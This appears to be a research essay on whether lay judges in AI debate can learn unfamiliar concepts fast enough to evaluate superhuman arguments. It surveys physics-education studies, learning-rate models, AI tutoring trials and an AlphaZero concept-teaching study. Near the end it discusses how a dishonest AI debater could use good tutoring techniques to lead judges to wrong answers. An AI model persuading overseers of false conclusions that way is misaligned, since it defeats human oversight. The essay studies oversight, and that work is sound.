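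Better teaching seems to help in quantum physics as it does in mechanics. Deslauriers and Wieman (2011), in *Learning and retention of quantum concepts with different teaching methods*, compared two similar groups of students on a conceptual test. The group with a popular traditional lecturer scored 19% lower than the group with interactive teaching. Majidy (2025), in *Addressing misconceptions in university physics*, interviewed 12 people who had each taught quantum physics for at least five years. They thought much the same methods work for misconceptions in quantum physics as in classical physics, though Majidy points out that lecturers may remember selectively or miss difficulties that students keep to themselves.

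Students progress much faster in Einstein-First, an Australian project that teaches relativity and quantum physics in schools. Children roll balls across stretched fabric to see how a heavy object can curve space, and fire foam bullets from toy guns to represent photons, the particles of light. In *Teaching Einsteinian Physics at Schools* (2017), Kaur, Blair and colleagues report large improvements on questionnaires after short programmes. They argue that children should learn these ideas before Newtonian physics, so that they don't have to unlearn it.

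This argument may be partly right, but the questionnaires mostly call for short answers, on points such as whether parallel lines can ever meet. A child who has drawn lines on a balloon can correctly say that they can. The volcano question requires students to use an idea to work out something they haven't been told, and a child could do well on the questionnaire without being able to do that. The two sets of results can therefore both be right. People can become familiar with the ideas of modern physics in a few lessons, but learning to reason with them takes much longer, and a judge needs to reason with them to decide whether a step follows.

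### Does the test measure understanding?

All the figures for mechanics depend on the assumption that a good score on the inventory means a student has the concept of force. Douglas Huffman and Patricia Heller disputed this in 1995. They found that students' answers to questions about the same part of the concept didn't correlate as they should if students had one coherent idea, and suggested that the test might measure scattered pieces of knowledge. Hestenes and Halloun defended the test. According to Hake, most physicists would probably agree that a low score shows a lack of understanding, and the argument is about high scores. If Huffman and Heller are right, students learn the concept even more slowly than their gains suggest.

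The same score may also mean different things for different people. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (Naylor, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,750 students in the United States with 1,016 at the University of Johannesburg. Even when a statistical model matched students on their skills in handling vectors, relating concepts to one another and reading graphs, 14 of the 30 questions were much easier for one group than for the other. Naylor and colleagues think the two groups reason differently about forces. The model matched students on only three broad skills, though, so the groups may also have differed in some way it left out.

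A more practical worry is that teachers prepare students for the test. The teachers who replied to Hake's questionnaire all thought they had avoided this, but any who hadn't would be unlikely to admit it. Hake's better argument is that the gains are too low, since a class whose teacher had gone through the questions in advance should have gained more than 0.69.

There is also some evidence that the learning carries over to other problems. In 30 of Hake's courses, students took a second, problem-solving test, and classes that scored high on one test nearly always scored high on the other, with a correlation of 0.91. But these are class averages, which can correlate strongly even if many students do well on only one test. Both tests also covered introductory mechanics, and Hestenes and Wells helped write both.

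Students may not try very hard on a test that doesn't count towards their grade, so their scores may understate what they know. In 11 of the 48 interactive courses in Hake's survey, the final test carried no credit, and the average gain in those courses was 0.49, almost exactly the same as for all 48. Herrera et al. and Van Dusen et al. discarded tests finished in less than five minutes, which removes the most obvious cases of clicking through. Low effort could still explain some of the shortfall, but probably not most of it.

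Researchers also disagree about normalized gain itself. Some have claimed that it favours classes with high initial scores. Coletta and Steinert reply that this bias disappears under careful analysis, and Von Korff and colleagues found no sign of it across their 600 classes. Normalized gain may still be a poor guide to individuals. Pawl, in *What can normalized gain reveal about individual learning on the FCI?*, found that the average gain poorly described what students with low initial scores learned, and that students who began with certain misconceptions gained less than others. Another weakness, according to McKagan and colleagues, is that some students get questions wrong after the course that they got right before it. They may have guessed correctly the first time, or the course may have confused them. The lower gains of beginners with strong misconceptions are probably more relevant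 to lay judges than the class average.

The evidence on forgetting is more encouraging. When Deslauriers and Wieman retested their quantum students 6 and 18 months after the course, both groups' scores had fallen by only a few per cent. People forget facts from university courses much faster. However, the students had spent a whole course on the subject, and the study gives no evidence that an idea learned in a single afternoon would last as long. A judge may not need to remember it that long, since most debates would end the same day.

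## How much practice does one new idea take?

Researchers can study how people learn a single idea more closely with tutoring software than with a whole physics course. The software gives students small tasks one at a time, tells them whether they got each one right, and records every attempt. Researchers can then count practice opportunities, which are attempts at a task that requires a given piece of knowledge, each followed by feedback.

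It isn't obvious what counts as one piece of knowledge. In an example from *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023), a student can solve 2 × 8 − 30 by working from left to right, but 30 − 2 × 8 requires knowing that multiplication comes first. If both problems needed the same knowledge, practice on one should help with the other. Researchers therefore try several ways of sorting tasks by the knowledge they require and keep the one that best predicts students' answers.

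### The additive factors model

Progress is awkward to measure in percentages, since getting from 90% to 95% is usually harder than getting from 50% to 55%. The additive factors model uses log-odds instead. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Someone who is right half the time has log-odds of 0. An accuracy of 25% corresponds to about −1.10, 65% to 0.62 and 80% to 1.39. The model assumes that every practice opportunity adds the same amount:

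ln(p / (1 − p)) = (θ + θᵢ + βₖ) + (δ + δᵢ + γₖ) × T

Here p is the probability that student i correctly answers a task that needs piece of knowledge k, and T is the number of times the student has already practised k. The first bracket is the starting point, made up of the overall average (θ), how far this student is above or below it (θᵢ), and how much easier or harder this piece of knowledge is than others (βₖ). The second bracket is the learning rate, made up of an average (δ), a difference for the student (δᵢ) and a difference for the piece of knowledge (γₖ).

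The original model left out δᵢ, so it assumed that everyone learns a given thing equally fast. Koedinger and colleagues added δᵢ because they hoped to identify fast learners.

### About seven attempts

They fitted the model to 1.3 million answers from nearly 7,000 students. The 27 datasets covered mathematics, science and language courses from late primary school to college. Most students had heard a lecture or read a text on the topic before they started practising. An answer counted as correct only if the student got it right first time without asking for a hint.

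The typical student started at about 65% accuracy and gained about 0.09 log-odds per practice opportunity, or roughly 2.5 percentage points at that level. In the median dataset, a typical student needed 7.24 opportunities to reach 80%, which Koedinger and colleagues treat as mastery. The mean was 12.27, so some courses required far more practice. According to Scott H. Young (2024), Graham Nuthall found a similar number in ordinary New Zealand classrooms, where students needed about five encounters with a piece of knowledge to learn it.

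The starting score of 65% may matter more for oversight than the seven attempts, because a judge in a debate gets explanations but no practice. Even after a lecture on the idea, these students got about a third of the tasks wrong. Some may not have listened, and a debater who answers the judge's questions can probably explain better than a lecturer. The data also don't show how much the students knew beforehand, so the lecture may have contributed anything from very little to most of the 65%.

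Some ideas take much more practice than others. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* (Koedinger, Blaser and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of model to college chemistry courses. Students started at similar levels on two ideas, with 34% on predicting differences in the melting points of ionic substances and 37% on calculating how a solution's concentration affects its vapour pressure. But they learned the melting-point idea three times as fast. At those rates, they would need about 19 opportunities to reach 80% on melting points and about 53 on vapour pressure. Both figures are extrapolations, since students practised the average idea only a few times. The slow progress on vapour pressure may also mean that the researchers had treated several ideas as one, in which case the difficulty lies in identifying the separate ideas.

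### Do some people learn faster than others?

Students started at very different levels but apparently improved at similar rates. In the 2023 study, a typical student from the lower half started at 55% and needed about 13 opportunities to reach 80%, while one from the upper half started at 75% and needed fewer than 4. When the researchers sorted students by learning rate instead, the slower half needed about 8 opportunities and the faster half about 7.

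If this is right, developers would have to recruit judges who already know most of the subject, because being a quick learner wouldn't be enough. For superhuman reasoning, such judges may not exist.

Two later studies found the same pattern. *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"* (Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, 2024) used data from more than 15,000 students learning geometry with MATHia, a tutoring program made by the researchers' employer. Differences between students' learning rates were again small, but average rates were much higher, from 0.16 to 0.48 log-odds per opportunity depending on the topic. At those rates, a student who starts at 65% needs two to five opportunities to reach 80%. The topics were mostly areas and circumferences, which may be quick to learn. Simpson and colleagues also warn that "all is not well" with the model on their data, because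 its estimates of the average starting point were very uncertain.

In the other replication, an AI system chose the pieces of knowledge and wrote the exercises. Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*, studied 7,161 users of their company's app, Campus AI, which turns students' course materials into short exercises. The users gained 0.066 log-odds per opportunity and reached 80% after a median of 7.22 opportunities. They learned facts slightly faster than rules and procedures.

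These numbers look very similar to the original ones, but learning a concept in this study could mean learning only its definition. For example, one of the concepts that Beauchesne and colleagues list is contractual capacity, for which the expected response is "legal ability to enter into a binding contract". A student who can match that phrase to the term might still not know whether a drunk customer can be held to a signed contract. The study didn't test whether users could apply what they had learned elsewhere, or whether they remembered it later.

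### How solid is the finding?

In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) closely reproduced the published results using 26 of the 27 original datasets. They then varied how much practice they included. The model fits a straight line through each student's attempts at a skill, which ranged from a handful to several hundred. In one online course, 16% of the practice sequences contained 80% of the answers.

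When Lee and colleagues kept only the first ten attempts at each skill, the estimated variation in students' learning rates rose by a median of 118% across 20 datasets, while the estimated variation in their starting points hardly changed. One likely reason is that people improve quickly at first and then level off. A line fitted to 300 attempts is mostly flat, so it misses the fast early learning that a line fitted to 5 attempts captures. Many programs also let students move on once they have mastered a skill, which leaves struggling students with the longest sequences of attempts.

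This result shows that the small published estimate depends on which attempts the model includes. Lee and colleagues say it doesn't show that students learn at substantially different rates. The original conclusion may still be right, but it is now much less certain that a fast learner would need only one attempt fewer than a slow one.

The average learning rate also rose, from a median across datasets of 0.088 log-odds per opportunity to 0.126, which would reduce the practice needed to get from 65% to 80% to about six attempts. Longer practice looks less promising. Lee and colleagues could separately analyse sequences of more than ten attempts in nine datasets, and in four of these the average student barely improved from one attempt to the next. Some of those students had probably already mastered the skill. Others may have been "wheel-spinning", or practising without improving.

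A study of music lessons in Chinese schools, *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, also found that improvement slowed after the first few attempts. Students' accuracy on a given pitch rose from 66% on the first attempt to 70% on the fifth, but only to 73% on the thirtieth.

Another objection is that the model doesn't count what students learn from the explanation as learning. In *Critique of Paper*, Skycak compares two students using the figures from the 2023 study. One starts at 75% after the explanation and needs three or four problems to reach 80%. The other starts at 55% and needs 13. Most people would say that the first student learns faster, but the model gives them similar learning rates, about 0.08 and 0.09, because the first has much less distance to cover in log-odds. It attributes the whole difference between them to what they knew at the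 start, which it measures after the explanation, so a student who understood the explanation at once looks like one who already knew the material.

Skycak describes teaching calculus to a class of five, who each did about 4,000 problems and averaged 3.6 out of 5 on the final exam. A younger student whom Skycak mentored did about 400 problems and got a 5. These are one teacher's recollections, and the younger student was exceptional, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that only prior knowledge matters. Skycak also argues that even the measured rates differ by a factor of two between the 25th and 75th percentiles. That seems too high, since the published medians of about 8 and 7 attempts imply a much smaller gap.

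The objection about the starting point is stronger, and it matters for debate because a judge mostly has to learn from explanations. The 2023 study didn't measure how much people differ in learning that way.

### An illustration with five ideas

Suppose a judge gains 0.1 log-odds per practice opportunity, which is close to the original estimate. Getting from 65% to 80% then takes about 8 opportunities, because the judge has to gain 0.77 log-odds. A judge who starts at 25%, perhaps because of a misconception, has to gain 2.49 log-odds to reach 80%, which takes about 25 opportunities.

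If a verdict depends on five such ideas, and the judge has an independent 80% chance of applying each one correctly, the judge will apply all five correctly only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If the judge guesses between the two sides the rest of the time, about two-thirds of the verdicts will be right.

To apply all five ideas correctly 80% of the time, the judge needs about 96% accuracy on each. A judge who starts at 65% accuracy needs roughly 25 practice opportunities per idea to reach that level, and one who starts at 25% needs roughly 42. At two minutes per opportunity, the five ideas would take about four hours in the first case and seven in the second.

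This is only an illustration, and the real numbers could be higher or lower. Someone who understands one of the ideas is more likely to understand the others, so the chance of understanding all five would be higher than a third. But the calculation assumes that the 40th attempt helps as much as the first, which the reanalysis and the music lessons make doubtful. It also assumes that somebody has identified the five ideas and written good exercises for each.

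### Why the ideas have to come in order

Five ideas are also harder to use together than one at a time. Psychologists commonly estimate that working memory, which holds whatever a person has in mind at the moment, has room for only about four separate items. Grouping items into chunks gets around this limit, but a person has to learn each chunk first.

How much this limit matters depends on the material. Someone learning Spanish can memorise the word for "bread" without knowing the word for "window". The psychologist John Sweller would say that vocabulary has low element interactivity, because the learner can deal with each word separately. The volcano problem from special relativity has high element interactivity. Whether the eruptions happen at the same time depends on the frame of reference, the frame depends on how the spacecraft is moving, and the correction for the light's travel time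 depends on distances measured in that frame. An explanation can introduce these ideas in separate sentences, but none of them makes much sense without the others, so the judge eventually has to think about them all at once.

Skycak quotes McDaniel and colleagues (2014), who had people learn a mathematical relationship from examples. They found that people with greater working-memory capacity learned it faster and were more likely to work out the underlying rule instead of memorising the examples.

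The order of learning matters because a person who has thoroughly learned the prerequisites can treat each of them as a single item and has room left for the new idea. Otherwise, they must work out the prerequisites and the new idea at the same time. Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues note in *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds* that many tutoring programs make students master the core prerequisites before they go on. If each of five ideas builds on the one before, the judge can't skip to the fifth, even if it is the only one in dispute.

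In the chemistry study, students who were bad at mathematics started lower on the ideas that involved it, but improved just as fast as the others. This complicates the account that weak prerequisites slow learning by overloading working memory. However, the software gave students hints with the mathematics whenever they needed it, which probably made up for much of what they didn't know. An AI assistant could safely give a judge the same help with arithmetic, which a calculator can check, but not with the physics in dispute.

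Even with practice, people seem to improve slowly at combining many pieces of information. In *Deliberate practice of diagnostic clinical reasoning reveals low performance*, medical students in their first two years worked through 10 or 11 practice cases. They averaged 7.5 out of 10 for the final diagnosis but 3.9 for justifying it. Their justification scores rose from 3.1 on the first case to 4.4 on the last, which is still poor. The students could often name the right disease without properly explaining why it was right, and a debate judge has to assess that kind of reasoning.

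### Why these skills may be the easy case

Most of the skills in these studies add to what students already know. Students learning the area of a circle or when to use "the" in English rarely have to give up a conflicting theory. Seven attempts may therefore be enough to combine familiar ideas but too few to reorganise them.

The model assumes that each attempt brings the student a little closer to the right idea, which is plausible for a formula. But feedback can teach a student to get one type of problem right while keeping the old idea. CP, the student who compared time to potential energy, could have learned to answer "moving clocks run slow" every time while still believing that time really passes at one rate. The software would have recorded steady progress, and her belief would have shown up only in a different kind of task. Researchers might then treat that task as a separate piece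 of knowledge with its own learning curve.

How researchers select data probably also makes learning look faster. Koedinger and colleagues used only datasets in which someone had already found a reasonably good way to divide the subject into pieces. When they tried worse divisions of the same data, the estimated learning rates fell. Researchers have spent decades working out how to divide school algebra, but nobody has done this for an idea that an AI system came up with last week. The system's own division may not match the pieces that people find natural to learn.

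Reorganising an idea isn't always slow, since some eighth-graders gave up the single-loop model of the circulation within two hours. People may also grasp some ideas suddenly, and an average gain per attempt describes that poorly. But the results from mechanics and relativity suggest that judges shouldn't count on learning that quickly. Students in those courses had far more than seven chances to think about force or time, and many still hadn't learned the concept by the end.

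All these students also found out after each attempt whether they were right, which a judge usually doesn't. Koedinger told KQED, for *A group of scientists set out to study quick learners*, that learning rates probably differ more when students work on paper without such guidance, because some are better than others at checking their own work. In a debate about a question that no human can answer, nobody can tell the judge whether the verdict was correct. The judge could practise beforehand on related questions with known answers, but would then have to transfer the idea to the question under debate.

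## Can a better teacher, human or AI, shorten the time?

A judge in a debate between very capable AI systems might get much better teaching than the students in these courses did. An AI debater can answer every question immediately and never loses patience. In 1984, the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that students with their own tutor finished about two standard deviations ahead of students in conventional classes, which means the average tutored student scored higher than about 98% of the conventional class. *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem* still uses this result as its benchmark.

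Later research found much smaller effects. In a 2011 review, Kurt VanLehn put the benefit of human tutoring at 0.79 standard deviations, enough for the average tutored student to beat about 79% of untutored students. VanLehn thought much of Bloom's figure came from holding tutored students to a strict standard on each unit before they moved on. Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan reviewed 96 randomised trials of school tutoring in 2020 and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations.

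In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of one hour of tutoring. Their 2,383 participants took a 27-question test modelled on the GRE, an American exam for graduate school applicants. They then spent an hour with a human tutor, an AI tutor or unrelated videos, and took a second test. The AI-tutored students improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or one or two more correct answers. This is about 0.38 standard deviations of the students' improvements, not of their scores, so it isn't strictly comparable with Bloom's figure. Students with human tutors improved by about half a percentage point more than those with AI tutors, a difference small enough for Northcutt and colleagues to call the two equivalent.

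The 13 AI tutors differed much more in price than in results. Gemma 4 31B, a small model that cost about seven cents a session, came within the study's margin of the human tutors. Gemini 3.5 Flash did about as well as GPT-5.5 Pro at a twentieth of the cost. Northcutt and colleagues tested each tutor separately without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these matches may be due to chance. If a more capable model hardly teaches any better, the limit may be how much a student can learn in an hour. Or all the models may have already known the GRE material well enough that extra ability made little difference.

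At least one experiment in physics teaching found an effect as large as Bloom's without individual tutors. Deslauriers, Schelew and Wieman (2011) compared two sections of a large university course during one week on electromagnetic waves. An experienced and popular lecturer taught one section for three hours. Two inexperienced teachers taught the other, where students spent the same three hours on questions and group problems with immediate feedback. On a 12-question test, the lecture section averaged 41% and the interactive section 74%, a difference of 2.5 standard deviations.

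The test covered exactly what the students had worked on that week, which probably explains much of the difference between this result and the modest effects on broader exams. A narrow test may be a fair model of a judge's task, since the judge needs only the few ideas the dispute depends on.

### An AI tutor at Harvard

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor with interactive teaching of this kind. In autumn 2023, 194 students in a Harvard physics course for life scientists had a lesson on surface tension one week and one on fluid flow the next. For the first lesson, one group worked at home with the tutor while the other went to class, and for the second the groups swapped. In class, students worked through problems together and the instructor gave feedback. Everyone took a short test before and after each lesson.

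Students' median score in the preprint rose from 2.75 out of 6 to 4.5 with the tutor, but only to 3.5 in class, according to Gary Liang's *AI tutoring outperforms active learning*. The gain with the tutor was more than twice as large, and the normalized gains would be about 0.54 and 0.23. *AI tutoring vs. active learning in physics* (2025), a blog post by an economics lecturer, reports a difference of 0.63 standard deviations after adjustment for the students' earlier results and knowledge of physics.

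Students also seemed to learn faster, spending a median of 49 minutes with the tutor compared with 60 minutes in class. Liang, who develops AI tutors himself, is sceptical of this comparison. The 60 minutes is the assumed length of the lesson, including any distractions, while recorded tutor times ranged from 32 seconds to 211 minutes. The evidence that students learned more is better than the evidence that they needed less time.

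The tutor was an ordinary language model that relied on a lot of human preparation. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* reports that Kestin gave it the correct solutions, because chatbots make things up, and the feedback notes he had planned to use in class. The students worked on the same activities as in the classroom. Kestin's instructions, which Liang reproduces, told the tutor to assume no prior knowledge, keep its replies to a few sentences and reveal only one step at a time. They also told it to encourage students who immediately asked for the answer to try the problem first.

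Kestin's co-author Kelly Miller gives a plausible explanation for the result in Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). She says that students with a strong background are sometimes bored in class, while those without one struggle to keep up. With the tutor, everyone could go at their own pace. A lone judge in a debate could do that too, so the comparison with a class may overstate how much an AI adds for someone who already has a good human tutor.

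The trial covered only one lesson per topic, and the students took the final test immediately afterwards. According to Harvard Gazette's *What if AI could help students learn* (2025), the researchers were still studying retention two years later. Harvard students are also unusually good at learning from explanations. Neither topic obviously requires students to give up a belief as basic as the idea that time passes at the same rate for everyone. Kestin told KQED that the tutor seemed to help with basic homework problems but not with advanced ones, though it used a 2023 model and newer models may do better.

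If the same doubling applied to the judge who had to learn five unfamiliar ideas, the estimate of four to seven hours would fall to between two and three and a half hours. That would still be much longer than most debates.

### A tutor that makes mistakes

Surface tension may be an easy case, but another trial dealt with misconceptions about force. In *From Intuition to Understanding*, Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025) had 165 introductory physics students take a modified version of the Force Concept Inventory. The treatment group then spent up to 40 minutes going through the questions they had got wrong. For each one, they explained their reasoning and exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The control group also saw which questions they had got wrong and explained their reasoning, but then talked to the AI about famous physicists. Finally, everyone took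 the original inventory.

The researchers presented the AI as a fellow student and warned that it could get up to 40% of questions wrong. It had answered only 59% of the modified inventory correctly when they tested it, even with written descriptions of the diagrams.

Weijers and colleagues excluded students who failed an attention check or rushed the final test, which left 141. Those who had discussed their mistakes improved from 50.7% to 73.2%, and the control group improved from 51.5% to 62.7%. The control group may have improved partly because the second test was easier and the students had already taken it two months earlier, or because they had a second chance to think about their mistakes. The discussion itself therefore added 10.5 percentage points, the difference between the final scores, or about three questions out of 30.

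The students improved by three questions in 40 minutes, while ordinary courses take seven to 15 hours of class per additional question. But these students were already halfway through a physics course, so they had probably met the right ideas and needed help applying them. The AI also focused on each student's own mistakes, and every question on the first test had a counterpart on the second that tested the same concept. Weijers and colleagues gave no later test, so the old intuitions may have returned within a week. Even so, the trial is good evidence that a short conversation can help someone who has learned an idea but doesn't yet use it reliably.

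The most surprising result is that students did about equally well on the matching question whether the AI's explanation had been clear, vague or wrong. Six physics graduate students read all 822 conversations and judged that the AI had explained the key concept clearly in about 55% of them and inaccurately in 11%. Nearly 20% contained at least one definitely wrong statement. Weijers and colleagues suggest that the students using the AI benefited mainly from thinking the problem through, and less from absorbing what it told them.

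If so, a judge could learn something useful from an imperfect debater. However, the researchers had given the AI the correct option for every question and told it to lead the student there. A student can learn which answer is right even from a muddled argument for it. The AI's 40% error rate was measured without this help, so it overstates how unreliable the students' partner was. The comparison also wasn't randomised, so the AI may have made most of its mistakes on questions that students found easier for other reasons. With only about 90 inaccurate conversations, the study could have missed a moderate harm.

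The students were not very critical, despite the warning. The graders judged that students accepted the explanation in 92% of conversations and seemed to accept a wrong account of the key concept in 6%.

### Whole courses and later tests

Effects shrink when the trial lasts longer and the exam covers more. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) studied 7,200 students in applied subjects such as statistics and forecasting. Teachers designed their own AI tools, including tutors, simulations and characters for students to interview. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or a term later. In exams without AI, mostly on paper and under supervision, the tools raised results by 0.26 standard deviations when each class counted equally and by 0.32 when each student did. This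 would move an average student to around the 60th percentile after a whole term, although the uncertainty range includes almost no effect.

For comparison, Li and colleagues cite a median improvement of 0.10 standard deviations across randomised trials in schools and a mean of 0.47 for active learning in university science. AI teaching therefore does better than most educational innovations, but perhaps no better than getting students to work through problems in class.

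*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a British trial in science lessons for 14- to 16-year-olds, found a similar effect of 0.33 compared with ordinary revision. But 31% of the students, and 38% of those in physics, did not take the final test. More of the dropouts came from the control group, which could have biased the result in either direction.

Few trials test whether students can use what they learned on something new. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) comes close. In this trial, human tutors supervised LearnLM, a Google model for teaching. After help from LearnLM, 66.2% of students correctly answered the first question of the next unit, compared with 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the AI may have had no advantage. Over a third of the students in each group got the new question wrong.

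*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment closer to a judge's situation. 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR and write an essay on it. Some could use an ordinary chatbot. In a test immediately afterwards, students without AI got 56.3% of the questions right. Access to AI raised this by 7.2 percentage points, so students with both a chatbot and a good introductory text still got more than a third of the questions wrong. A week later, when nobody could use AI, the students who'd had access to it were still 3.9 points ahead of the others, who averaged 50.0%. The questions covered facts and basic mechanisms, which are easier to learn than how to find a flaw in an argument.

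The benefit seemed to depend on how students used the chatbot. Those who asked it to explain things kept their advantage, but those who had it write their essay had lost theirs a week later. The second group was probably only about seven people, so this result is weak on its own.

Other studies also suggest, however, that help from AI can hinder learning. In a trial in Turkish high schools, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some students an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice. Once it was taken away, these students scored 17% lower on an exam than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided this harm. According to Liang, students solved more problems while they had that version and thought they had learned more, but it produced no significant gain in learning. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study by Shen and Tamkin in which software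 developers used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library, then did substantially worse on a test without it.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) looked for the same effect in the records of an online mathematics course from 2020 to 2025. Once AI was available to do the problems for them, students retained less of the material they had studied unsupervised, as measured by supervised tests. The researchers used 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions, so the software's choice of questions can't explain the decline. But access to AI wasn't randomly assigned, and students changed in other ways over those years.

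A judge who wants to finish quickly has the same temptation as these students, because asking a debater what a step means and accepting the answer is easier than working out what would follow if the step were false.

### Learning chess from AlphaZero

In all these studies, the teacher explained something that human experts already understood. The closest test of a superhuman teacher is probably in chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing itself and became much stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero that human players didn't seem to use, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

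AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers inside its neural network. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, so that a suitable list of weights, v, can score how strongly a position shows the concept. To find one, they compared a sequence of moves that AlphaZero chose with worse sequences that it had considered and rejected. They then looked for the simplest v that scored the chosen sequence at least as high at every step:

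minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are AlphaZero's internal numbers after t moves of the chosen and rejected sequences, respectively. The term ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Keeping it small makes most of the weights zero, so v leaves out whatever is irrelevant. For concepts that involve avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

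This method produced many candidates, and the researchers first tested whether another machine could learn them. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only concepts that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human ones, which eliminated 27.1% of the remainder. Fewer than two in 100 candidates survived both filters. The grandmasters therefore worked on concepts the researchers had selected for being easy to teach, at least to a machine. This doesn't mean that people couldn't learn 98% of what AlphaZero knows, because many of the rejected candidates were probably familiar ideas or applied to only one position.

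Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but without names or explanations for the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
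| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left the opponent's king slightly exposed, which made it worthwhile for AlphaZero to give up its queen several moves later. Each part of the plan was familiar, but the grandmaster had missed the combination. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept behind this and a second puzzle in words, but acknowledge that their explanation may not fully capture it. An incomplete explanation would be a serious problem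 in a debate, where the debaters have to put the concept into words.

The study had no control group of grandmasters. Seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's strange plans may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves, whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely search for unusual ideas. They could have checked by showing some grandmasters AlphaZero's play in random positions, as they did with the machine student. That student learned much less from random positions than from examples of the concept, but it can't have been looking for strange moves as a person might. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, which matters a lot with only about 12 per person.

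All four players were current or former world champions. The researchers chose them because they suspected that only people at the limits of human knowledge could learn these concepts, and they noted that other players might need a different kind of teaching. The nearest equivalent in a physics debate would be a judge with a Nobel Prize. Even these players missed more than half of the puzzles after studying the examples, though their study time was limited and they might have improved with more. The result makes it plausible that the best experts can learn some superhuman concepts, but gives no reason to expect that laypeople can.

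### Teachers with an answer key

The teaching in these studies was all meant to help the student reach the right answer. Kestin gave his tutor the solutions, Weijers and colleagues gave theirs the correct options, and AlphaZero's wins had shown that its judgement was sound. But in a debate between two rival answers, at least one debater has to argue for a wrong one, and a consultant does so half the time.

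The techniques that make a good tutor would also help a dishonest one. Weijers and colleagues instructed their AI to persuade students to change their minds by starting from familiar ideas and building up gradually with simple examples. If they had entered a wrong option as the correct one, the same instructions would have produced something much like a dishonest consultant. They didn't test that version, so their trial doesn't show whether students would have learned less or learned the wrong physics.

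A superhuman debater would also have to teach without a curriculum. Kestin's tutor followed lessons refined over years by physicists who knew which ideas students needed and in what order. Lacking such lessons may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because the AI tutors in the GRE study planned their own lessons and wrote their own exercises. But they worked from a list of each student's mistakes on the first test, and whoever compiled that list had to know the right answers.

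Students tutored by GPT-5.4 mini, one of the smaller models, disputed its answers to about 11% of the mathematics exercises they attempted. Northcutt and colleagues didn't establish how often the students were right. Any competent mathematician could check, but nobody could if the exercises depended on a concept that only the AI understood.

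## Can people tell whether they have understood?

A judge without an answer key still has a feeling about whether an explanation made sense. Bowman's rule that judges should stay at 50-50 until one side fully satisfies them depends on this feeling. The rule protects against mistakes only if judges feel satisfied more often when they have understood an argument than when they haven't. Psychologists call it an illusion of understanding when someone believes they understand something but a test shows that they don't.

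### Learning more and feeling it less

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared what 149 Harvard students learned in physics classes with what they thought they had learned. The researchers randomly divided each of two introductory mechanics courses into two groups for two consecutive classes. In the first class, on the forces that keep objects at rest, one group heard a polished lecture while the other worked on problems in small groups. In the second, on fluids, the two groups swapped methods.

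Everyone got the same handouts and saw the same solutions, so the classes differed only in whether students tried each problem before the instructor solved it. The instructors hadn't seen the tests, and the colleague who wrote the tests hadn't seen the slides.

At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and then answered 12 questions on the topic. They scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after active classes than after lectures, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average student in an active class scored higher than about 68% of the lecture students, but about 71% of the lecture students rated their learning higher than that student rated theirs.

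The researchers later interviewed 17 of the students. Fifteen found the active classes disjointed, and 14 mentioned frustration and confusion. All but one found the lecture easier to follow. The students seem to have taken the effort of solving problems as a sign that they weren't learning, but that effort was probably why they learned more.

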